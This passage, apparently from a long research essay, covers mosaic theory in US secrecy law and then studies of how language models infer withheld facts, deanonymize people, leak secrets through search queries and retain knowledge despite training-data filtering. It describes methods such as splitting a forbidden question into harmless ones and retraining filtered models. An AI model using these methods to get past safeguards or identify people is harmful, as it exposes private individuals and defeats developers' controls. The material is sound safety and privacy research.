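The law allows inference partly because analysts' work makes share prices more accurate, and because it is aimed mainly at betrayal of trust rather than at who makes money. Those reasons do little to address a developer's worry about resource acquisition. An AI system that made $1.9 million a year from car-park images could buy as much computing power as one that made the same amount from illegal tips.

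## The mosaic theory in national security secrecy

In national security law, the mosaic theory is the claim that pieces of information that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Securities law lets analysts profit from combining such pieces, but US secrecy law often lets the government withhold them so that foreign intelligence services cannot combine them.

Suppose a defence ministry employs 200 engineers, one of whom works on a secret project. The ministry publishes all its staff's travel dates, and a park authority publishes the days when it closes a moor for unexplained tests. The secret engineer travels on every test day, while each of the others has a one-in-ten chance of travelling on any given day. About 20 of the others will also have travelled on the first test day, and about two on both of the first two. After three test days, there is an 82 per cent chance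 that only the secret engineer has travelled on all of them.

On its own, the third date is no more revealing than either of the first two. It identifies the engineer only because the other two are already public, so a censor who examined each date separately would approve all three.

### Three cases about the CIA

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and then wanted to write a book about it. He had signed an agreement not to reveal classified information. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the agency could check his writing before publication and remove classified information that was not already public. If he objected, a judge could ask whether an item was classified and already public, but not whether it should be secret.

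One reason, a practical one, was that the importance of an item often depends on many others, so what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" can matter a great deal to someone with a broad view. The Fourth Circuit thought judges could not learn enough about foreign intelligence to acquire that view. Judge Craven agreed with most of the ruling but objected to a flat ban on reviewing classification. He would have presumed that the agency was right and let Marchetti try to prove otherwise.

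The CIA first demanded 339 deletions from the book but reduced them to 168 after negotiating with Marchetti's lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. The agency apparently did not consider about half of the deletions worth contesting.

Later cases arose under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, subject to nine exemptions. In 1976 Morton Halperin asked the CIA for its fee agreements with private lawyers, and their bills, since 17 June 1972, the date of the Watergate burglary. The agency withheld the names and fees of lawyers who had worked on covert operations. Such lawyers set up companies, bought property and arranged new names for defectors.

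In *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1980), the CIA argued that an analyst could work out the size and nature of an operation from a large legal bill. At $100 an hour, for example, a $50,000 bill means 500 hours of work, far more than a change of name should take. The court found this argument weaker than the one for withholding the lawyers' names, but accepted it because a fee might help an analyst fit other pieces of information together, as in a jigsaw puzzle.

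The Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985) concerned MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour that ran from 1953 to 1966. Some of its researchers secretly gave people drugs such as LSD, and at least two people died. Two campaigners asked for the names of everyone who had taken part. The CIA released the names of 59 institutions that had consented, but withheld the names of 21 others and all 185 researchers.

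The Supreme Court held that the CIA's director could withhold even "superficially innocuous information" if it might help an observer identify a source. There were 185 researchers at 80 institutions, an average of just over two at each, so a reader who knew the research subject and the university could often have worked out who did the work. The Court also gave the example of a subscription to an obscure Eastern European technical journal. Anyone can buy the journal, but the fact that the CIA reads it shows what the agency is interested in.

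### Classification by compilation

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) has a narrower rule. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an "association or relationship" that the individual items don't reveal and that meets the order's standards for classification. In the example of the engineers, the ministry could classify a table that shows the travel dates beside the closures and leave both lists unclassified.

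An official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Officials may not use classification to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified.

The order was still in force in August 2026. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), by ISOO, the office that oversees classification, states that the order defines the current rules. It also reports a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals to the panel that makes final decisions on declassification. More than half of these appeals arose because an agency had missed a deadline.

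The compilation rule restricts the compiled information, whereas *Halperin* and *Sims* let the CIA withhold the individual pieces. The rule therefore burdens the public less but is easier to defeat, since anyone with the two original lists can rebuild the table. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a newspaper compared the lists itself, officials could not use the order to classify the result.

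### Reasons to defer, and reasons not to

Judges have reason to trust an agency's word because they lack training in intelligence, they see only a few of the pieces, and a mistake could lead to deaths. Congress also told them to give substantial weight to agencies' statements. In *Halperin*, the D.C. Circuit added that any prediction of harm is partly speculative. It did not require proof that earlier disclosures had done damage, because a competent foreign intelligence service would exploit them without drawing attention to itself.

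Courts have maintained this trust even against the opinions of people who, unlike the judges, knew the subject well. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) lists people whose contrary opinions received little or no weight, including a retired CIA historian and a former ambassador who had personally prepared some of the disputed records.

In 2005 David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of the theory. He considered it "essentially valid" but argued that agencies had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable and open to abuse and overbreadth, according to the abstract in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*. He urged judges to examine mosaic claims more closely. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) similarly distinguishes between the theory as a fact about the world, which is uncontroversial, and the way governments usually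 use it, as an argument for doing something.

Such an argument can become unfalsifiable. If a piece of information looks trivial, the agency can say that pieces of a mosaic always do. If nobody can point to past harm, the agency can say that the enemy may have concealed it. Missing information can also count as a piece. After the attacks of September 2001, the government closed some detainees' immigration hearings to the public. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* describes how an appeals court upheld the closures, partly because information missing from a public hearing might show terrorists what investigators had not yet discovered.

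An agency could test a mosaic claim by giving skilled outsiders the publicly available pieces and seeing whether they find the secret. The FBI apparently tried something similar. In a 2019 opinion, Judge Williams recounted that the bureau's director had published an article in 1982 about a test called "Operation Mosaic", which concerned seemingly innocuous information.

Judges rarely seem to demand much evidence. In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) graded the statements that agencies submitted in lawsuits over classified records. Courts upheld the government's claim 76.2 per cent of the time when the statement was substandard, and the quality of the statement made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. The study does not separate mosaic claims from other claims about classified records. Some of the records may also have deserved secrecy despite a poor defence, but agencies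 have little reason to write good explanations if poor ones can succeed.

Closer review sometimes finds mistakes. When the *Washington Post* sued for records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, the court took the unusual step of appointing an expert to examine a sample. The Defense Department then reconsidered and released many documents, including, Perlin notes, the text of an Associated Press news report.

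### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

In the late 1970s the journalist Howard Morland set out to show that the basic design of the hydrogen bomb was no longer really a secret. He had little scientific training and no security clearance. He read encyclopedias and other public sources, toured weapons factories with official permission and interviewed people who knew the subject. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, sent a draft of his article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. In March 1979 the government sued to stop publication.

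The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government also argued that it could censor facts from public sources if combining them made them dangerous enough. This claim went well beyond those in *Halperin* and *Sims*, where the CIA withheld its own files.

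Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary ban on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He concluded that the article contained vital concepts that he could not find in public sources. He did not regard it as a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner. He chose to risk damaging the freedom of the press by wrongly stopping the article rather than risk contributing to a nuclear war by wrongly allowing it.

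While the magazine appealed, other people showed how much information was already available. A researcher for the defence found a sensitive weapons report, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote his own account in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September, and the government abandoned its suit the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

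As a result, no appeals court decided whether the government may censor a private person's mosaic of public facts. The case is good evidence that such mosaics are possible, since the government thought an amateur had come close enough to the truth to justify a lawsuit. Foreign readers probably learned more about the article's accuracy from the lawsuit than they could have from Morland. In *Sims*, the Supreme Court later acknowledged that merely explaining why something must stay secret can also give information away.

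The secret Morland uncovered also differed from those in the CIA cases. A covert lawyer's name is an operational fact, but a weapon's design principle is general theory about physics and engineering. Morland used particulars from factories and interviews to work out a principle that the government had tried to keep out of textbooks. Inference in the financial cases usually runs from theory to particulars, but it can evidently also run from particulars to theory.

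An earlier student project had raised the same concern. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a crude atomic bomb on paper from textbooks, declassified reports and inquiries to companies, according to Fast Company's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge*. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him no classified information. Dyson gave the paper an A, took it out of circulation, and said he was frightened by how easily Phillips had collected the information. Phillips had no nuclear material, which governments guard much more effectively than books.

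The Fast Company essay argues that language models can do what Phillips did, but faster, on a larger scale and without judging whether to complete the mosaic. Models can almost certainly combine public documents quickly, but speed matters less if the plan still needs something that no document can supply, such as nuclear material.

### Commercial data and language models

Governments also assemble mosaics about their own citizens. US agencies buy records of people's movements, web browsing and purchases from data brokers, and do not count this as surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make phone companies hand over seven days of location records, and in June 2026 it extended this reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies maintain that the warrant rule doesn't apply to data they buy.

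Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* argues that language models make these purchases more dangerous. Older software joined two databases by finding a name or phone number that appeared in both. A language model can read unsorted reports and social media posts and recognise a person from what they wrote and how they wrote it. The essay quotes the head of Anthropic, who warned that AI could turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over whether its models could be used for mass domestic surveillance.

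The essay also warns that models can be confidently wrong. A false picture of someone may be worse for them than a true one, because it can put them on a watchlist, a listing that is almost impossible to challenge.

This practice fits badly with the government's arguments for secrecy. The government has argued that one lawyer's fee could expose a covert operation, yet it buys bulk records of people's movements without a warrant, arguing that it isn't compelling anyone to hand them over. The records reveal the same things when combined, however an agency obtains them. Just Security had earlier argued, in discussing the bulk collection of phone records, that if combining small facts justifies official secrecy, it should also justify protecting privacy. The law professor Orin Kerr has asked how a court could tell when a collection of facts has become a mosaic. Anyone who tried to limit an AI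 system's knowledge piece by piece would have to answer the same question.

Even a clear answer might be hard to apply to a trained model. Feldman argues in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026) that US intelligence rules assume separate records that staff can label, search and delete. A language model mostly stores statistical patterns from its training data, although it sometimes memorizes passages. Under guidance from November 2024, agencies that train a model on protected data should follow the existing rules on storing and searching it, but Feldman thinks these rules cannot sensibly apply. Classification by compilation has a similar difficulty, because a model that has learned from both lists contains no table that an official could mark "secret".

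### Restricting pieces, pictures or the broad view

A developer who removed facts to keep an AI system from reaching a conclusion would have the same problem as the censor in the example of the engineers. A thousand facts can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nobody could check them all, and a newly published fact could reveal the conclusion when combined with facts the developer had already approved. The developer therefore could never know that a list of forbidden facts was complete. A rule broad enough to cover every fact that might contribute would have to include travel dates, legal bills and magazine subscriptions, and would leave the system with very little information.

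This objection is weaker when a picture depends on one essential piece. Hiding all the closure dates would protect the engineer, however much else became public. Hiding only one of the three dates would leave about three suspects, and a spy could follow all of them. The hydrogen bomb was harder to protect because Morland and Hansen had put together separate accounts. Plans to gain money differ in the same way. Avraham Eisenberg could probably have replaced Mango Markets with another lending platform, but the Bybit hackers needed a way into one particular approval system.

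A developer could have the system refuse to give the assembled answer instead of removing the pieces. This resembles the compilation rule and would leave far more information available for ordinary use. But a user can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones and combine the answers. David Glukhov and colleagues, whose research the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes, include such attacks among the basic limits of censoring a model's output. To prevent them, the system would have to detect when a series of requests added up to a forbidden question, and it would have no access to questions the user had asked a different system.

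A third possibility follows from the reasoning in *Marchetti*. If a piece of information seems trivial to the uninformed, a developer could withhold general theory from a system, which might then read every piece without seeing how they fit together. Secrecy law can't make foreign analysts forget what they know, but a developer can choose what a system studies. This is a serious argument for restricting general theory rather than facts, but Morland's success counts against it. He had little scientific training and still worked out much of the missing theory from particulars. A system that reasons well and has access to enough facts might do the same with economics.

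## How far AI systems can infer withheld facts

How hard it is for an AI system to work out a withheld fact depends partly on how many possibilities it has to rule out. This can be measured in bits of information, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Singling out one of the world's 8.2 billion people takes about 33 bits (2³³ is about 8.6 billion), which a few ordinary clues can provide. No theory provides any of the 128 bits needed to work out a randomly generated 128-bit encryption key.

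### Where the bits come from

A clue that fits a fraction f of the candidates supplies log₂(1/f) bits of information. A person's sex supplies about 1 bit. A date of birth and a US postal code supply about 15 bits each, because most living people were born on one of roughly 30,000 days and there are roughly 30,000 postal codes. Together the three clues supply about 31 bits, more than the 28 needed to identify one of the 250 million people who lived in the United States in 1990. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that these clues uniquely identified 87 per cent of the US population.

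The clues fail for the other 13 per cent partly because people are not spread evenly. A university town, for example, has thousands of residents of nearly the same age. The bits of information from each clue can also be added together only when the clues are independent. Someone who knows that a person lives in Lisbon learns almost nothing more from hearing that the person speaks Portuguese.

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer trying a trillion a second would need about five billion billion years on average to find the right one. Better reasoning doesn't shorten the search, because a random key has no connection with its owner's habits or business. Messages encrypted with the key depend on it, but an outsider can't deduce the key from them unless the cipher has a flaw.

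The facts someone might need for a plan to gain money lie between these extremes. The firm and city sizes in this table are invented.

| Withheld fact | Possibilities | Bits | What could supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which supplier a firm uses for some software | 20 suppliers | 4 | Job adverts, suppliers' lists of customers |
| Which employee approves payments | 50 employees | 6 | Job titles, knowledge of how firms divide duties |
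| An employee's home address | 300,000 homes in a city | 18 | Property records and directories |
| A ten-digit account number | 10 billion numbers | 33 | An invoice or a payment record |
| A random 12-character password | About 5 × 10²³ strings | 79 | Only a person or system that holds it |

General theory helps most with job roles. Someone who knows that firms usually separate the staff who enter payments from the staff who approve them can rule out most of the 50 employees. If three are left, only 1.6 bits of information are missing. The price that triggers a forced sale of pledged shares is even easier to infer, because the loan's terms fully determine it.

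Identifying an account number takes as many bits as identifying a person, but hardly any clues narrow it down gradually. A customer who receives the firm's invoice can read the whole number. The number of bits therefore shows how hard a fact is to obtain only if one also knows where the bits could come from. Limiting guesses also makes a fact harder to obtain. A four-digit PIN takes only 13 bits, but a cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong tries protects it well.

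People also choose secrets that are easy to guess. A random twelve-word recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet typically encodes 128 bits, but an OpenAI test model got into a wallet using common phrases. Systems that hold a secret can also leak it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that an AI adversary extracted full Social Security numbers from agents that used Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even when a model refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless answers carry a little information about the secret. The agents already had the numbers, so this result is not evidence that a system can find an arbitrary number by reasoning.

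### Deriving, recalling and looking up

Researchers often use "inference" for three different abilities of an AI system: deriving a fact from other facts, recalling a fact from its training data, and looking a fact up by working out what to search for and recognising the answer.

A system could learn of Barnaby Joyce's New Zealand citizenship, for example, by inferring it from his father's history, recalling it from news reports or searching for a register entry.

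Deleting documents from the training data prevents recall but, like cutting off the internet, doesn't stop a system from deriving the fact.

### Facts scattered through training data

If developers delete a dangerous fact from the training data, other documents may still contain indirect evidence of it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could piece such evidence together. They gave five famous cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction between the labelled city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away.

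A person could solve this puzzle with a globe. The distance from one known city puts the unnamed city somewhere on a circle, a second distance leaves two possible points, and a third leaves one. The model had a harder task, because it met the statements separately during training and couldn't look back at them or write out its reasoning when it answered. It still named the right city 56 per cent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also use the answer to identify a local food, putting a 57 per cent probability on the right one when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

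In another task, models saw only the results of single coin flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time takes at least 122 flips at a 90 per cent confidence level. The models gave poor answers when asked for the bias directly. But in 22 of 24 training runs of GPT-3.5, the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers were enough to identify which coin it had seen.

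These experiments tested the ability to derive facts, but identifying the cities also required recall, since the model had to know already where Paris is. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the distance statements in the prompt instead of the training data, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. In the original experiment, it had probably identified the cities during training rather than when it answered.

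The researchers cautioned that success varied a lot between runs and with the wording of questions, especially on harder tasks. Every document in their specially built datasets bore on a hidden fact, whereas real training data would mix the evidence with many irrelevant pages. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much more complex reasoning that a real safety problem would require. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks they gave to both, which suggests the ability grows with scale.

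*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about what models can do. The researchers invented people with names like XenoGlimmer and trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on facts about their birth years. A model might learn that BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010 and that XenoGlimmer was born in the same year as BlissfulHarbor. The main model gave the correct birth year for people like XenoGlimmer 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as guessing among 20 years. It was always right when the prompt contained both facts.

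The models could evidently do the reasoning but didn't retrieve the facts they needed. When Hu and colleagues trained the main model to write down two people's birth years before comparing them, its accuracy rose from about 51 per cent, again close to guessing, to 93.5 per cent. Similar training hardly helped with XenoGlimmer's birth year, because the model first had to remember who shared it.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest because their experiments differed. In the city experiment, the model could use thousands of statements to infer a city it already had a lot of information about. The birth-year experiment used smaller models, which had to link two isolated facts about unfamiliar people.

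Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine facts they have learned. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, facts about fictional characters, such as who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models learned the individual facts almost perfectly. They did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where a character's spouse was born, but did well when they could write out the intermediate step.

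Models could also often answer at once if one of the two facts was a real one from their original training. For example, after learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often name that language's creator when asked who created Kevin's favourite language. This combination matters most for a plan to gain money. An agent that has just learned an operational fact, such as the name of a firm's supplier, can combine it with general knowledge from its training.

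Later models combine facts much better without writing anything down. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions that combine real facts in unusual ways, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of two-step questions and 3.9 per cent of three-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 and 34 per cent right when the prompt ended with filler text, a count from 1 to 300. Gemini may sometimes have done hidden reasoning, which would inflate its scores. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. The questions mix recall with a short derivation, and models released since are probably better at them.

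Follow-up work has also found that models can infer things about their own training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to always take the risky option and could then report that they were risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that, after training on examples that confirm what reliable sources say, models absorb more from those sources than from unreliable ones.

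When a model reasons poorly without writing out its steps, that is reassuring for people who monitor its written reasoning. But it does little to stop the model from inferring a withheld fact, because an agent can usually write out as many steps as it needs.

### Agents that search and match

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from attempts to identify people in anonymous data. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, after removing details that might identify them. Lermen and colleagues ran a web-searching agent on the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. They judged that it identified 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, and it refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Nobody has confirmed the identities, and the agent never tried the remaining 92 scientists, so 9 of 125 is an approximate minimum for the whole set.

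The agent did better on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, it identified 67 per cent of the users for $1 to $4 each, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. These users had made no effort to stay anonymous, so people who had would be harder to identify.

These tests mainly measured how well the models could look facts up, though the models also used some inference to decide whether a candidate fitted. Recall may have helped too, because the training data probably included Hacker News. But in a related test, letting the model reason more raised the share of people matched at 99 per cent precision from 36 to 45 per cent, which recall alone would not explain.

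The same researchers also raised the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000. A correct match then took 16 bits of information instead of 10, but the share of people matched at 90 per cent precision fell only from 68 to 55 per cent. In a test on film discussions, the program matched 3 per cent of the users who had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

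In 2008, researchers showed that a few known ratings could pick out a customer in the anonymous film ratings Netflix had released for a competition, the Netflix Prize. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) revisited this case in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They gave an agent the records of 1,000 users and a handful of ratings by one of them. On average, half of those ratings were off by a star, and the dates were off by up to three weeks. The table shows how often each method found the right record.

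| Ratings supplied | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With only two ratings, GPT-5 did much better than the hand-built method, whose best result, with a looser setting for dates, was 60.2 per cent. GPT-5 made more use of weak hints, such as how close two dates were, whereas Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved. The agent chose one anonymous record from a pool that was certain to contain the right one and didn't name anybody, although Ko and colleagues describe the 79.2 per cent as reconstructed identities. Choosing from that pool takes 10 bits of information, rather than the 33 needed to single out one person in the world. The agent had no web access, so the test measured whether it could derive the match from the data it was given.

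The researchers also tested a web-searching agent on 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. These histories were chosen for their repeated references to particular places, jobs or interests. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate.

Agents sometimes make such links without being asked. In a third test, models answered ordinary questions, such as whether people who write reviews spend more, using two tables of customers or staff. One table was anonymous, and the two had one person in common. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 77 per cent of cases on average, and GPT-5 in 13 per cent. An instruction to protect privacy reduced these rates to 7 per cent for Claude 4.5 and zero for GPT-5. Each table had only ten records, so the models had to infer very few bits of missing information.

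In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) separated recall from looking up by running models with and without web search on interviews whose subjects the researchers could already name. Without search, open-weight models, which anyone can download, identified 15 to 28 per cent of the subjects. With search, agents identified the right person in over 88 per cent of the cases where that person appeared in a result. Searching for the right thing was therefore harder than recognising the answer, which was fairly easy.

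Privacy instructions stopped some of these agents from naming anyone, but they still retrieved the right person in up to 62 per cent of the interviews. A system that declines to state a fact may therefore have already found it, and an agent could act on it without stating it.

### Firms, contracts and courts

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people rather than firms or institutions. No published experiment appears to test whether a model can work out the kind of facts the Bybit hackers needed, such as which supplier a company relies on and whose computer gives access to the supplier's software.

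The closest test on real companies used earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements*, removed the names of companies and people from 327 transcripts. A model with 27 billion parameters and no search tools gave the company's exact stock-market symbol for 66 per cent of them. If there are about 4,000 companies to choose from, identifying one takes about 12 bits of information. The model's training data probably included material about these companies, and perhaps the calls themselves, so this was mainly recall.

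The study mainly aimed to predict which companies would later have to correct their published accounts. A simple program that read the transcripts ranked such a company above a similar one 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Public information, such as the company's size and losses, gave 65 per cent, and adding the transcripts made no detectable difference. The large model scored slightly higher, but it was released after the corrections, so its training data may have included them. It seems much easier to tell from the words of a call which company is speaking than whether there is a problem in its accounts, which the managers themselves may not have noticed.

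In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) ruled out recall by using fictional companies. A research agent read a company's private documents and searched the web, while a second model tried to infer the documents' contents from the search queries alone. In one example, the agent searched twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at a shop called Lee's Market, then searched for something else involving the figure 15 per cent. An observer could infer that the shop's traffic had grown by 15 per cent.

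With a small model as the research agent, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0 per cent of the tasks. Training the agent only to answer more questions correctly raised the rate to 51.8 per cent, because the agent sent more queries. Training that also penalised leaks reduced the rate to 6.5 per cent. The observer had to derive the facts, but the agent's queries supplied much of the answer. Before the privacy training, 43 per cent of them named the company and 17 per cent contained a percentage. An observer who understood retailing but hadn't seen the queries could not have worked out the 15 per cent figure.

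Contracts allow a purer test of whether a reader can derive a withheld fact. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tests whether a human or machine can recover a hidden term from the rest of the document. The method is biased because a term that the parties wrote down may have left traces elsewhere in the contract, such as cross-references. According to the paper, the test also reveals little about terms the parties disagreed on or didn't want a court to supply. Someone trying to learn a confidential term would presumably find a notice period much easier to guess than a negotiated price, because its wording is standard.

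Careful anonymization has worked in at least one institution. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a study that found a low risk of language models identifying people in well-anonymized Swiss court decisions. Lermen and colleagues report that the same study found high identification rates on Wikipedia text. The study tested models older than the agents of 2026, and its researchers expected that the risk might grow.

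Removing everything that a reader could infer also damages a text. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) lists 8,053 statements that readers could infer from 514 personal, corporate and government texts, about 16 per text. More advanced models were better at removing the sensitive statements, but they still had trouble keeping the harmless ones. Several sentences may each reveal a little of the same secret, and an editor who cuts them all also removes any other information in them.

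## Removing names and particulars from training data

Developers already filter dangerous biology and personal data out of training data. The biology filter removes whole documents on the subject, whereas the personal-data filter removes names, addresses and numbers but keeps the rest of the document. Keeping an AI system ignorant of economics would require a subject filter like the one for biology, while withholding operational facts would require something closer to the personal-data filter.

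### How a subject filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most thorough public tests of subject filtering. The researchers filtered training data to try to keep models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. The paper focuses mainly on open-weight models, because an attacker can retrain them. The filter had up to four steps.

1. A language model read 15,231 research papers that experts had linked to biological threats, and listed their technical terms.
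2. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in those papers and not in papers on general biology. This left 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus".
3. A program searched every training document and flagged those that contained at least two of the terms.
4. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the flagged documents and removed those it rated as probably dangerous.

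The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list had flagged, which was about 35 million documents, or 8.42 per cent of those in the main stage of training. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage, which cut the share of documents removed there from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent.

In tests on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98 per cent of the threat-related ones, but around half of those it flagged were harmless. The classifier also made mistakes, such as removing a news story about oil prices, presumably because the story mentioned Covid. The story was a simple example of supply and demand, in which traders expected lockdowns to reduce demand and producers might change their output in response.

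O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). When a model had to rate each of four possible answers separately, the strong filter reduced its accuracy on the threat-related questions from 36.3 to 24.4 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell less, from 43.0 to 35.4 per cent. The average score on four tests of general ability fell only from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent, and it rose slightly with the weaker filter.

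### Retraining and looking things up

The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the removed subject. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this retraining, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times what models could withstand when developers had only suppressed the knowledge after training.

The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so a determined attacker could get the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of finding suitable text might stop such an attacker. The threat-related documents and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to put together. Someone who wanted to restore a model's knowledge of economics would not have this difficulty, because economics textbooks are cheap and many are free.

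Filtering also did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and included that summary with the question. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Circuit breaking, a further technique that disrupts a trained model's processing of a subject, stopped the models from using the summaries. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the summary.

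The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, so this result is stronger evidence that a filtered model can read than that it can plan. But reading is enough to use many operational facts, such as an account number that an agent finds on an invoice and only has to copy.

O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage in this weakness, because a company that runs its own model could filter a subject out of the training data and give trusted users a version that looks up the subject in a database. An economics filter could work the same way, but a mortgage adviser would then need a database covering most of ordinary commercial life.

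### Precise facts and scattered knowledge

Filtering has been less successful at changing how models behave. O'Brien and colleagues cite Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who filtered out toxic and other harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on knowledge that is "precise in nature and arises only from a small subset of training documents". Toxicity, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, does not require precise knowledge.

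Nobody has tested this hypothesis on the knowledge used in plans to gain money, so applying it here is an extrapolation. An account number meets both conditions because it is exact and appears in very few documents, if any. A known flaw in a program also meets them if only a security notice and a few articles describe it. Removing those documents would not stop a model from rediscovering the flaw by reading the code, or from finding new flaws, as agents have done with smart contracts.

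Supply and demand doesn't meet the second condition because it also appears outside textbooks. The hypothesis contrasts knowledge with behaviour, so it doesn't directly cover knowledge spread over millions of documents.

Contract law includes both general theory and specific rules. The idea that people who break a contract may have to pay damages appears in a great many documents. But the US ban on onion futures is a precise rule that few documents mention, so a filter could probably remove it. A legal filter might therefore remove many published rules and leave most of the general theory.

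If the same keyword step were used to build an economics filter, "price" would not meet the 40 per cent requirement, because most of its occurrences are outside economics papers. "Moral hazard" probably would, so the filter would likely remove textbooks but leave shopkeepers' forums in the training data.

Results in medicine are a reason to doubt this pessimism. Researchers have since made small models very bad at medicine, even though people write about illness almost as casually as about money.

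### Filtering words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. They did this because models can learn a subject from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from stray French phrases in English web pages.

A classifier first estimates whether each token is medical, using the words on both sides of it. The developer can then let the model read the medical tokens without training it to predict them, or replace them with a marker so that the model never sees them.

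Replacing the tokens worked better. With this treatment, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They were slightly worse at biology and no worse at other sciences or the humanities.

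Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. This is encouraging, although even the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, was tiny by current standards. The models with replaced tokens were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, refusing about twice as often as the unfiltered model without refusing many more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily distinguish a subject it was trained on from one it was not.

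### Confining knowledge and suppressing it

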